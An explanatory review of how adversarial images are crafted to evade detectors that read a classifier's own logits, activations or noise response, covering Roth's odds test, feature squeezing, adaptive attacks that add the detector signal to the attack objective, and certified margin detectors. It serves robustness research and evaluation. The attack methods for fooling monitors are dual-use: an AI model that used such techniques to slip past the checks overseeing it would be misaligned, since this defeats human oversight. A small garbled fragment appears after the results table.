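# Evasion of monitors built from a model's own internal or output statistics

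## What is a monitor built from a model's own statistics?

People sometimes alter the input to a neural network, such as one that sorts images or answers questions, to make it fail. One defence is to add a monitor, a separate program that accepts or rejects each input, without changing the network. Many monitors use numbers that the network itself produces: the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, the values its inner layers compute, or how much either of these changes when the input or the network is disturbed. These monitors often need little extra computation because the network already computes many of those numbers. Evasion is the attempt to get a malicious input past a monitor by making its numbers look ordinary.

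Evasion predates deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on fooling simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Much of the later work uses images, partly because pixels, unlike words, can change by any small amount. An image classifier is also the easiest example to understand.

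### From an image to a predicted class

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the work of layer k as

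Fᵏ(x) = ReLU(Aᵏ · Fᵏ⁻¹(x) + bᵏ)

Here A and b hold the weights that the network learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The numbers that come out of the inner layers are the activations. The last layer produces the logits Z(x), one score for each class, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

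The predicted class C(x) is the one with the highest probability. With three classes, cat, dog and truck, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 87%, 12% and a little under 2%, so the prediction is "cat".

Training changes a model's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out how changing the image would change the output. To do this, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. A positive number means that raising that colour value slightly would raise the score in question (say, the logit for "dog"), and a negative number means that it would lower the score. The attacker can use these signs to decide which way to change every pixel at once.

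Small changes to every pixel at once can shift a model's score a lot. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why with simple arithmetic. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then moving each input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and moves of 0.03, the score rises by about 9, while "dog" trailed "cat" by only 2 in the example above. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by less than 0.2.

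Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen. They changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by shifting each colour value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Several detectors rely on this difference between aimed and random changes.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

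An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Given a classifier C and an original input x with true class y, the attacker wants a nearby x′ with C(x′) ≠ y or, in a targeted attack, C(x′) = t for a chosen wrong class t. The change should be small enough that a person would still see the original object. Because human perception is hard to put into a formula, researchers instead set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance.

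Two distances are most common in the literature. The maximum-per-pixel distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. An attacker limited by this distance can alter every pixel, as long as no colour value changes by more than the limit (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017, *Feature Squeezing*). The Euclidean distance, written L₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it allows many tiny changes or a few larger ones.

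A detector can withstand attacks limited by one measure of distance and fail against attacks limited by another. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests its detector under a maximum-per-pixel budget of 8/255, meaning 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and also under a Euclidean budget of 3.0. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of only about 1.7, so for pictures of that size the Euclidean budget allows every change that the per-pixel budget does and many more.

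### Detectors and their error rates

A detector computes a single number from the input, the detection signal s(x), and flags the input if s(x) reaches a threshold τ. If low values are suspicious, flipping the sign of s(x) gives the same rule. For example, the image-smoothing detector of Xu and colleagues runs the classifier on the original picture and on simplified copies, such as one in which a filter has evened out neighbouring pixels. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's, and the largest total is the signal. A total is 0 if the two predictions agree exactly and 2 if each is certain of a different class. If smoothing lowered the probability of "cat" for the picture above from 87% to 10% and raised "dog" by the same amount, the signal would be about 1.5.

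Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how the classifier responds to ordinary images. It was 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0029 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which smoothing barely changes the classifier's output.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Judging a detector requires both, since one that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. If a service receives a million ordinary images and a hundred attacks a day, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 90 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

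Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary inputs. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack has a higher signal than a randomly chosen ordinary input. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, attacks tend to have lower signals than ordinary inputs.

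The AUC can make a detector look much better than it would be in practice, because it averages over false positive rates too high to be usable. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own detector on CIFAR-10 under the maximum-per-pixel budget, its AUC was 79%, but it caught only 39% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 22% at 1%. On photographs of house numbers, under the Euclidean budget, the AUC was still 72%, but the detector caught only 2.4% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have caught about twice as many. Carlini and Wagner recommend that every proposal report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which seems more useful than the AUC.

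### Three kinds of signal

The signals that researchers have tried fall roughly into three families, according to what the detector reads.

**Response to a disturbance.** The detector disturbs the input or the network and measures how much the output changes. Image smoothing is one way to disturb the input. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) instead adds random noise to the input and measures the change in the logits. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) disturbs the network using dropout, a training technique that switches off random inner units. It leaves dropout on, runs the same image 50 times and measures the variance of the outputs, which is zero if every run gives the same output. These methods all assume that an ordinary image is well inside its class, while an adversarial one has only just crossed a boundary, so a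 small disturbance can move it back.

**Position of the activations.** Here the detector asks whether an input's activations lie where those of ordinary inputs lie. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that real photographs occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that an attack pushes an image off that region, towards the wrong class but not into the midst of it. To measure this they took the activations φ(x) of the last hidden layer and compared them with those of every training image s in the predicted class:

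K(x) = Σₛ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how close activations must be to count as similar. K(x) is large when many training images of that class have activations similar to those of x, and a low value suggests an attack. Combining this density estimate with the dropout signal gave AUCs of 85% to 93% on several image collections, against attacks that did not take the detector into account.

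A simpler way to use activations is to train a small classifier on them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far include one among the detectors they compare, and an activation probe on a language model applies the same idea to a property such as harmful intent. Unlike a density estimate, which needs only ordinary examples, a classifier trained to recognise attacks also needs examples of attacks. Feinman and colleagues saw this as a drawback because nobody knows how many of the possible attacks the training examples cover.

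**Properties of the output.** The signals that take the least computation come from the final layer. Confidence is the largest of the softmax probabilities, and a low value suggests that something is wrong. A related signal, energy, is computed from all the logits. For language models the usual counterpart is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the words of a text, as it does with gibberish. However, a model can be confident in a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks they used to test their smoothing detector for high confidence, because the classifiers they used averaged over 99% confidence on ordinary digits and 92% on CIFAR-10, and a low-confidence prediction would have stood out.

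Other authors group detectors slightly differently. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, distinguishes detectors that transform the input, those that use statistics of the hidden layers, and those that look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour. The signals have stayed in use, and *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, still takes hidden-layer density and dropout uncertainty as its points of reference.

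### Three attackers

How well a detector works depends on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge, and most later work uses some version of these levels.

An unaware (or "zero-knowledge") attacker makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone, without knowing that a detector is present. A detector that misses these examples isn't worth using, but catching them is only weak evidence that it works well.

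A perfect-knowledge attacker knows which detector is in use and all its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. This is the strongest form of white-box access, and few real attackers have it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it is still worth studying because it shows how a system performs in the worst case, without requiring a guess about what an attacker will find out.

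The partly informed ("limited-knowledge") attacker falls between them, knowing the type of detector and how it was trained but not its parameters or exact training data. Such an attacker can build a similar detector, develop an attack against it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Carlini and Wagner call this a black-box attack. It would count as gray-box in the NIST vocabulary, since black-box access in the strict sense means seeing only the system's outputs, or nothing at all.

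Attacks by either of the two informed attackers are adaptive, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

The change in practice reflects a difference in what the two rates depend on. The false positive rate depends on ordinary inputs, which do not change when a detector is installed, while the true positive rate depends on which attacks were tested, and the attacker chooses the attacks. Carlini and Wagner describe a test that separated attacks from real MNIST digits very well because the border pixels of real digits are nearly always exactly zero and the usual attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, they found no difference between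 attacks and real images for the test to detect. The test relied on a property of MNIST, and even there an attacker could leave the border pixels unchanged.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats a warning against the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. Differences in noise response, density and confidence might be quirks of particular attacks, or they might reflect something that no attack can avoid. The question is whether a signal that separates today's attacks from ordinary inputs will also separate attacks designed to evade it.

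## What did noise-response detectors measure, and why did they seem to work?

Roth and colleagues' test runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and checks whether the noise moves the logits towards one particular class other than the predicted one. In their experiments, this often happened with attacked images and rarely with ordinary ones. For attacked images, that class was usually the correct one, so the same measurement could be used both to detect an attack and to correct the prediction.

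### From logits to a test

Let i be the class that the network predicts for an input x, and j any other class. The test starts from the difference between their logits:

Dᵢⱼ(x) = Z(x)ⱼ − Z(x)ᵢ

This is negative, because the predicted class has the highest logit. The detector then adds random noise η to the image and averages the change in the difference over many draws of noise:

gᵢⱼ(x) = average over η of [ Dᵢⱼ(x + η) − Dᵢⱼ(x) ]

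A positive value means that noise raised class j's logit relative to the predicted class's. In an invented example, an ordinary image has a logit of 9 for the predicted class and 1 for class j. Under noise these average 8.5 and 1.2, so class j's logit minus the predicted class's goes from −8 to −7.3, and the statistic is 0.7. An adversarial image has logits of 12 and 2, which average 7 and 6 under noise. The difference goes from −10 to −1, and the statistic is 9. A threshold of 3 separates the two images. A detector that only looked for changed predictions would have missed the adversarial image, because its predicted class still leads by 7 to 6 under noise.

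With more than two classes, one threshold for raw changes would work badly, because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Suppose that noise typically moves ordinary cat pictures towards "dog" by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and towards "truck" by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A change of 1 is then unremarkable for "dog" but very unusual for "truck". Roth and colleagues therefore standardise the statistic separately for each pair of classes:

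ḡᵢⱼ(x) = (gᵢⱼ(x) − μᵢⱼ) / σᵢⱼ

Here μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the change across training images of class i and draws of noise. In the example, the change of 1 becomes 0.5 for "dog" and 4.5 for "truck".

Each pair also has its own threshold τᵢⱼ, and the detector flags the image if ḡᵢⱼ(x) reaches τᵢⱼ for at least one class j. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out images, both ordinary and attacked, to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping the false positive rate below 1%.

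The simplest rule for recovering the true class picks the class j whose statistic exceeds its threshold by the most, and keeps the original prediction if no statistic exceeds its threshold. A second version uses a separate small classifier for each predicted class, which takes the standardised values for all the other classes as input. This gave better corrections but needs attacked images for training.

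The noise came from several distributions at several strengths, with 256 draws from each, and the detector took a majority vote among them. The network has to process every noisy copy, so computation time grows in proportion to the number of copies. Roth and colleagues report that taking fewer draws from only the best source worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster.

### Why noise would undo an attack

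Random noise should have little effect on a classifier's output for an ordinary image, partly because developers often add noise during training for this purpose and partly because of geometry. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to push an image across a class boundary, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the noise has to be about 55 times as long.

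Attacked images might respond differently to noise because an attack searches for a change that works on one exact image. Roth and colleagues conjectured that common attacks overfit to that image's details, so noise would partly undo them and push the logits back towards the true class.

Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were farther from the nearest class boundary than ordinary images, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The usual assumption that attacked images lie closer to a boundary therefore does not explain why the test seemed to work. By the √d rule, noise would have to be about 15 to 20 units long to carry either kind of image across the boundary. This fits their finding that adding noise to attacked images raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but did not make it the most probable. The test therefore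 uses the direction in which the logits move.

They explain that direction by the shape of the region around an attacked image. They took flat slices through the space of possible images, each containing the original, the attacked image and one random direction perpendicular to the line between them, and averaged the true class's probability over many slices. This probability collapsed along the line from the original towards the attacked image, but recovered with a sideways step from the attacked image. The attacked image therefore lies in something like a narrow cone surrounded by the true class. A random step in a space of 3,072 dimensions is almost entirely sideways, so noise tends to lead out of the cone.

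The activations of the last hidden layer showed a similar pattern. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations, so the most efficient way to make class j overtake class i is to push the activations along the difference between the two classes' weights. The attacks pushed much further in this direction than random changes of the same size did. Adding noise then moved an attacked image's activations further along the direction between the wrong and true classes than it moved an ordinary image's activations along any comparable direction.

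The test would fail if the network were a plain weighted sum of its inputs, because noise that averages to zero would then raise the logit difference as much as it lowered it. The statistic would be zero for every image, attacked or not. The test therefore depends on how the network's output curves around attacked images, which researchers have to measure for each network and attack. Roth and colleagues left open which kinds of model have the curvature the test needs.

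### The original results

One standard attack takes repeated small steps within its perturbation budget. The test caught 99.1% of the adversarial examples this attack produced against a wide residual network, a strong CIFAR-10 classifier of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it caught 99.6% to 99.9%, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. Running the attack longer made almost no difference.

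The attack cut the wide residual network's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. The correction raised it back to 92.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only to 96.0%. The main alternative was adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. With that training, a network of the same design reached 55.2% under attack and 87.3% on ordinary images. The test seemed much better because it required no retraining of the network and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

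Roth and colleagues also tried attacks they had not used to train the correction step. On a smaller seven-layer network, the test caught 96.1% of examples from a version of the attack with a Euclidean budget, at 1.0% false positives. It caught 91.6% of examples from an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, at 4.8% false positives. In a separate experiment, stronger attacks were easier to detect. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) improved detection further with a version of the test based on a trained classifier, then bypassed the method.

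None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Roth and colleagues also tested a defence-aware attacker, who knew what kind of noise the detector would add. This attacker optimised the usual attack's goal averaged over many noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would still be wrong after the detector added noise. They also tried attacking the test statistic directly, but found that averaging worked better.

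| CIFAR-10 network | Standard attack: detected (false positives) | Defence-aware attack: detected (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 75.5% (2.8%) |
| Four-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 81.3% (4.1%) |

Roth and colleagues took this as evidence that even an informed attacker could not evade the test. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

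 weaker evidence than that. More than a quarter of the attacks on the wide residual network got through. The attack's goal was also incomplete. It rewarded the wrong class for staying ahead under noise, but did nothing to keep that class's lead on the noise-free image down to an ordinary size. In the worked example, the attacked image scores 9 partly because its lead of 10 had so far to fall. Tramèr and colleagues later evaded the test completely with a better-chosen goal.

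### Does the pattern hold on other networks?

Researchers still propose detectors of this kind. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, applied one to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Their networks output a single probability of disease, and the detector measures how much this probability changes under weak noise. The threshold is two standard deviations of the changes seen in ordinary images. Across three networks, three image collections and four standard attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks on average (range 81.7% to 99.8%), with 3.0% false positives.

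They explain this by the size of the noise, which is small compared with the image but large compared with the attacker's change. I don't think that can be the whole explanation, because the attacker's change is still fully present in every noisy copy.

In a plain weighted sum it would keep its full average effect, so here too the detector must depend on curvature in the network's output. Noise also had a stronger effect in these two-class problems than on CIFAR-10, since it almost always returned the prediction to the true class.

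On some networks the pattern reverses. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. They measured how far noise n moves the image's representation φ(x), the list of numbers that CLIP compares with the text:

drift = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Attacked images drifted less than ordinary ones under weak noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability", and their defence therefore treats a small drift as the warning sign. The attacked images' drift rose disproportionately only under stronger noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) runs the check under strong noise instead, where attacked and ordinary images can be told apart.

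This result shows that attacked images are not always less stable than ordinary ones. A detector that flagged large drift under weak noise would have flagged CLIP's ordinary images more readily than the attacked ones. The result does not directly contradict Roth and colleagues, because drift measures movement in any direction, while their statistic measures only movement towards a particular class.

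### Simplifying the image

Feature squeezing, introduced by Xu and colleagues, simplifies the image in a fixed way instead of adding random noise. People can recognise an object in a picture with fewer colours or less fine detail, so they reasoned that the extra detail mostly gives attackers more ways to manipulate the image. Removing it should change the prediction for an attacked image but not for an ordinary one.

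One of their simplifications, or "squeezers", reduces the number of brightness levels. With b bits per colour value, it replaces each value v by

round(v × (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. A pixel at 0.10 becomes 0, even if an attacker first raises it to 0.40. This suits handwritten digits, which are already nearly black and white, so the MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Colour photographs need more levels, and even four bits per colour cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.84% to 93.11%.

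A second squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. The third, non-local smoothing, averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

Xu and colleagues combined squeezers because each works best against different attacks. On MNIST, the one-bit squeezer caught nearly all the attacks that spread their changes over many pixels, but only about 56% of examples from a strong attack that changes a few pixels a lot. Median smoothing over a three-by-three window caught 89% to 100% of those. The best combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%.

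The combined detector did worse than those averages against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of examples from the simple one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and 55% from its repeated version. Xu and colleagues suspected that these older attacks make larger changes, which survive the squeezing.

Feature squeezing also compares probabilities, which can hide a large change in the logits. Suppose a squeezer changed the attacked image's logits from 12 and 2 to 7 and 6, as noise did in the example above. The wrong class's probability would fall from almost 100% to 73%, and the total difference across both classes would be about 0.54. That is less than half the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector would accept the image.

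Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, but only on MNIST. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels by any amount, and on 1% when it could change each pixel by at most 0.3. They concluded that squeezing makes it harder for an informed attacker to succeed, but not impossible.

### Noise response combined with effort

An attacker can pass a noise test by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore added a second test meant to catch those images.

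Their first test adds Gaussian noise and totals the changes in the class probabilities, much as feature squeezing does. The second runs an attack on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change the model's prediction. The detector rejects an image if noise changes the output too much or if the attack needs too many steps. The second rule treats an image that is hard to attack as suspicious because ordinary images are easy to attack. They have wrong-class regions close by, in directions that an attack finds quickly but random noise almost never hits. The distances that Roth and colleagues measured, 0.27 for ordinary images and 0.37 for attacked ones, are consistent with this.

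Yu and colleagues expected an attacker to have trouble passing both tests, because an image just over the boundary should fail the noise test and one far beyond it should fail the step count. They checked this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the attack ignored the detector, the noise test alone separated attacked from ordinary images perfectly. When the attack also tried to reduce the noise response, the responses of attacked images soon overlapped with those of ordinary images, but at about the same point the step counts began to distinguish the two groups.

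The trade-off also appeared when they attacked the whole detector, with thresholds set for a 20% false positive rate. Against one version of the attack, the noise test caught 58.5% of adversarial images, while the count of steps towards a chosen class caught 20.5%, about the same as random flagging. Against another version, the noise test caught only 6.6%, but the step count caught 72.4%. On ImageNet, the combined detector always caught at least 49%, while feature squeezing caught less than 1%. The attacker could change each colour value by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, which often left visible distortion.

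These results were unusually good against an informed attacker, but a detector with a 20% false positive rate would be hard to use. At a 10% false positive rate, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26%. Checking an ordinary image took about five seconds, nearly all of it spent on the step counts.

The detector did worse on CIFAR-10, with worst cases of 37% and 19% at the same two false positive rates. Yu and colleagues point out that neither of their assumptions holds well there, because their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network and smaller images lie relatively further from class boundaries. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

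Even on ImageNet, the detector works only if attacked images cannot be both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary. Ordinary images are routinely both, and Tramèr and colleagues later found adversarial examples that are both as well.

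## Why might an attacker be able to imitate any such signal?

Most of the attacks that noise-response detectors caught targeted only the classifier. They produced images that responded strongly to noise, and the attackers' objective didn't penalize that. But a detection signal is a number computed from the image, just like the logit for "dog". An attacker who can work out which pixel changes raise the logit can often work out which ones lower the signal, and can then look for an image with a high logit and a low signal.

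### The attacker's problem

Let x be the original image, y its true class and ε the perturbation budget. The attacker wants an image x′ that meets three conditions:

- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change fits the budget
- C(x′) ≠ y, so the classifier gets the image wrong
- s(x′) < τ, so the detector accepts it

The budget is easy to enforce, because the attacker can trim any change that goes over it. The other two conditions depend on neural networks and can carve up the space of images in complicated ways. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that this makes a detector harder to attack than a classifier alone. With only a classifier to fool, the attacker can push a single score as far as the budget allows. With a detector as well, the usual approach is to merge the two conditions into one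 number and make it as small as possible within the budget:

L(x′) + λ · s(x′)

Here L is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and λ sets how much weight the detector gets. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary attack.

The idea of imitating legitimate inputs is older than most of the detectors. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) added a "mimicry" term that pulled attacks towards regions where known legitimate samples were common. With this term, the attack took a less direct route but was less likely to get stuck at a point that the system still detected.

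An attacker may not even need to know the signal's formula. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method that picks a genuine image xₜ from another class and makes the activations φ of the attacked image as similar as possible to those of xₜ:

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖² within the budget

If an attack image produced exactly the same activations as a genuine image, any detector that uses only those activations would compute the same signal for both, so it would have to either accept the attack or reject the genuine image. A noise-response detector also uses the network's outputs on noisy copies of each image, so those would have to match too.

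### What the argument assumes

This works only if the attacker can follow or approximate the computation behind the signal, an image that meets all three conditions exists, and the search finds it.

An attacker can follow the signal's computation most easily when the signal is differentiable, meaning that it has a gradient. Some detectors include steps without a useful gradient, such as rounding colour values, where a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which the attacker runs the real computation but replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Attackers can also estimate a gradient from the outputs alone by trying small changes to the input. Some searches need no gradient of the signal and only check whether the detector accepts a candidate image. Tramèr and colleagues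 used this kind of search to evade the detector that combines a noise test with a count of attack steps.

A gradient gives the direction in which the signal falls fastest from the current image, but not how far the signal can fall within the budget. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient at every step even when no image within the budget would evade the monitor.

An attack fails either because no suitable image exists or because the search was too weak to find one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for weak searches. The test replaces the classifier's last layer so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the allowed perturbation size, then reruns the same attack. If the defence includes a detector, the guaranteed example must also be one the detector accepts. If the attack doesn't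 find an example, the search is too weak to support any claim about the original defence. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an input has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The original input is at (−1, 0), and the classifier mislabels any altered version whose x₁ is at least 0. The nearest such point is (0, 0), so without a detector the attacker needs to move the input only a distance of 1. Suppose also that genuine members of the other class have a high x₁ and an even higher x₂, such as (1, 2).

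Detector A uses the signal x₁ − x₂ and flags values above −0.5. It accepts the original point and the genuine point (1, 2) because both have a signal of −1. It flags (0, 0), which has a signal of 0 because it has moved towards the other class in x₁ but not in x₂.

To evade Detector A, the attacker needs x₁ to be at least 0 and x₂ to be at least 0.5 higher than x₁. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (0, 0.5), at a distance of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. This is 12% farther than the attacker must move to fool the classifier alone. An attacker who can move at most 1.1 therefore cannot evade the detector, even though both the signal and the classifier's score are weighted sums with exact gradients everywhere.

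With a budget of 1.2 a solution exists, but the weighted sum may miss it. If L is −x₁, the outcome depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Where the attack ends | Signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 | Wrong class, but flagged |
| 0.36 | (0.05, 0.59) | −0.54 | Wrong class and accepted |
| 0.5 | (−0.15, 0.85) | −1.00 | Accepted, but still the right class |
| 1 | (−1, 1.20) | −2.20 | Accepted, but still the right class |

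Only values of λ between about 0.35 and 0.40 work. At 0.5, the attacker uses too much of the budget lowering a signal that is already low enough, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. In a neural network, the attacker doesn't know the right range in advance, and the range can change during the search. Their alternative works on one condition at a time and skips any that the image already meets.

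They tried this idea on a detector that compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network, which receives a transformed version of the image. The detector's designers had reported evasion rates of at most 9%. With the same budget, the improved search succeeded in 93% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, which shows that the earlier attacks had missed images that could evade the detector.

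Designers now often run this kind of attack on their own detectors. *USAD* (2026), for example, subtracts its detection statistic from the attacker's goal, weighting the two terms equally (λ = 1 in the table). Testing only one weight can make a detector look stronger than it is.

Detector B flags every input with x₁ above −0.5. An attacker can't evade it with any budget, because the attack requires x₁ to be at least 0 and avoiding the flag requires x₁ to be at most −0.5. But the detector also flags (1, 2) and every other genuine member of the second class that the classifier recognises, so the system could never return that class.

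### Signals that the decision does not depend on

The classifier doesn't use x₂, so the attacker can raise it to lower Detector A's signal without affecting the decision. Detector B's signal depends only on x₁, which the attacker has to raise.

There are detectors in between. If the signal is x₁ − k·x₂ and the threshold stays at −0.5, the cheapest evasion costs

√(1 + (0.5/k)²)

Detector A has k = 1, and Detector B has k = 0. At k = 0.1, the cost is already 5.1, but the detector would also flag the genuine point (1, 2), where its signal is 0.8. In this example, tying the signal more closely to the decision makes evasion harder but also causes more false alarms.

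A signal is therefore easy to imitate when an attacker can change it a lot without changing the model's decision. This is probably often possible with images. In a picture with 3,072 values, the direction that lowers the signal fastest will almost never be exactly the one that restores the correct class. The part of that direction that doesn't affect the decision plays the role of x₂. If that part is small, the attack may still be impractical.

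Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran similarly argue in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that many detectors rely on subtle properties that a model doesn't need in order to classify well. For example, a classifier can be accurate even if its output on adversarial images doesn't change much when noise is added. An attacker can therefore make an image that lacks this sensitivity to noise and is still misclassified.

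Their criterion is about what a model needs in order to classify well. The two-dimensional example is about what the attacker can change without affecting the decision, which seems more useful for judging a particular detector, because a signal can be partly tied to the decision and still be easy to evade. Detector A's signal contains x₁, for instance, but the attacker evades it by changing x₂.

Hosseini and colleagues also conclude, too broadly, that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments covered one network on CIFAR-10 under one budget, and a detector can use logits in a way that rules out evasion.

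### When no solution exists

Detector B flags far more inputs than it needs to. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, the detector only needs to flag inputs within ε of the boundary, where x₁ is between −ε and ε. An input that starts on one side of the boundary cannot move past that band. The detector can then accept genuine members of either class that lie further out.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Its signal is the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. If the logits can change by at most M times the Euclidean distance that the image moves (M is called a Lipschitz constant), then the difference between any two logits can change by at most √2 · M · ε within the budget.

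The wrong class's logit is lower than the true class's on the original image and exceeds it by at most √2 · M · ε on the attacked image. The margin on the attacked image therefore can't exceed that amount either. A detector that flags every margin up to √2 · M · ε catches every successful attack within the budget, even if the attacker knows every parameter and has perfect gradients. With M = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71.

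However, ordinary images can have small margins too. For most standard networks, the provable values of M are too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate M separately around each image, which weakens the guarantee. On one standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack tested within the budget, but were provably certain to reject only 62% to 82% of those attacks. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of ordinary images. Adversarial training of the classifier, which tends to widen the margins, cut this to 32.2%.

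Other designs build the rejection into the classifier. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) train networks with several extra "abstain" classes. For some images, they can prove that the network either classifies the image correctly or abstains under every change within the budget.

These guarantees also involve a trade-off between robustness and performance on unaltered inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) found this trade-off in two-class problems where the classifier may decline to answer, regardless of how the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

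Solutions can also be scarce without a formal guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make an image's logits match those of an image from another class when the classifier is adversarially trained. They expected their logit-matching attack on the noise test to work poorly on such classifiers, and left open how well the test would perform with them.

### Why randomness does not hide the signal

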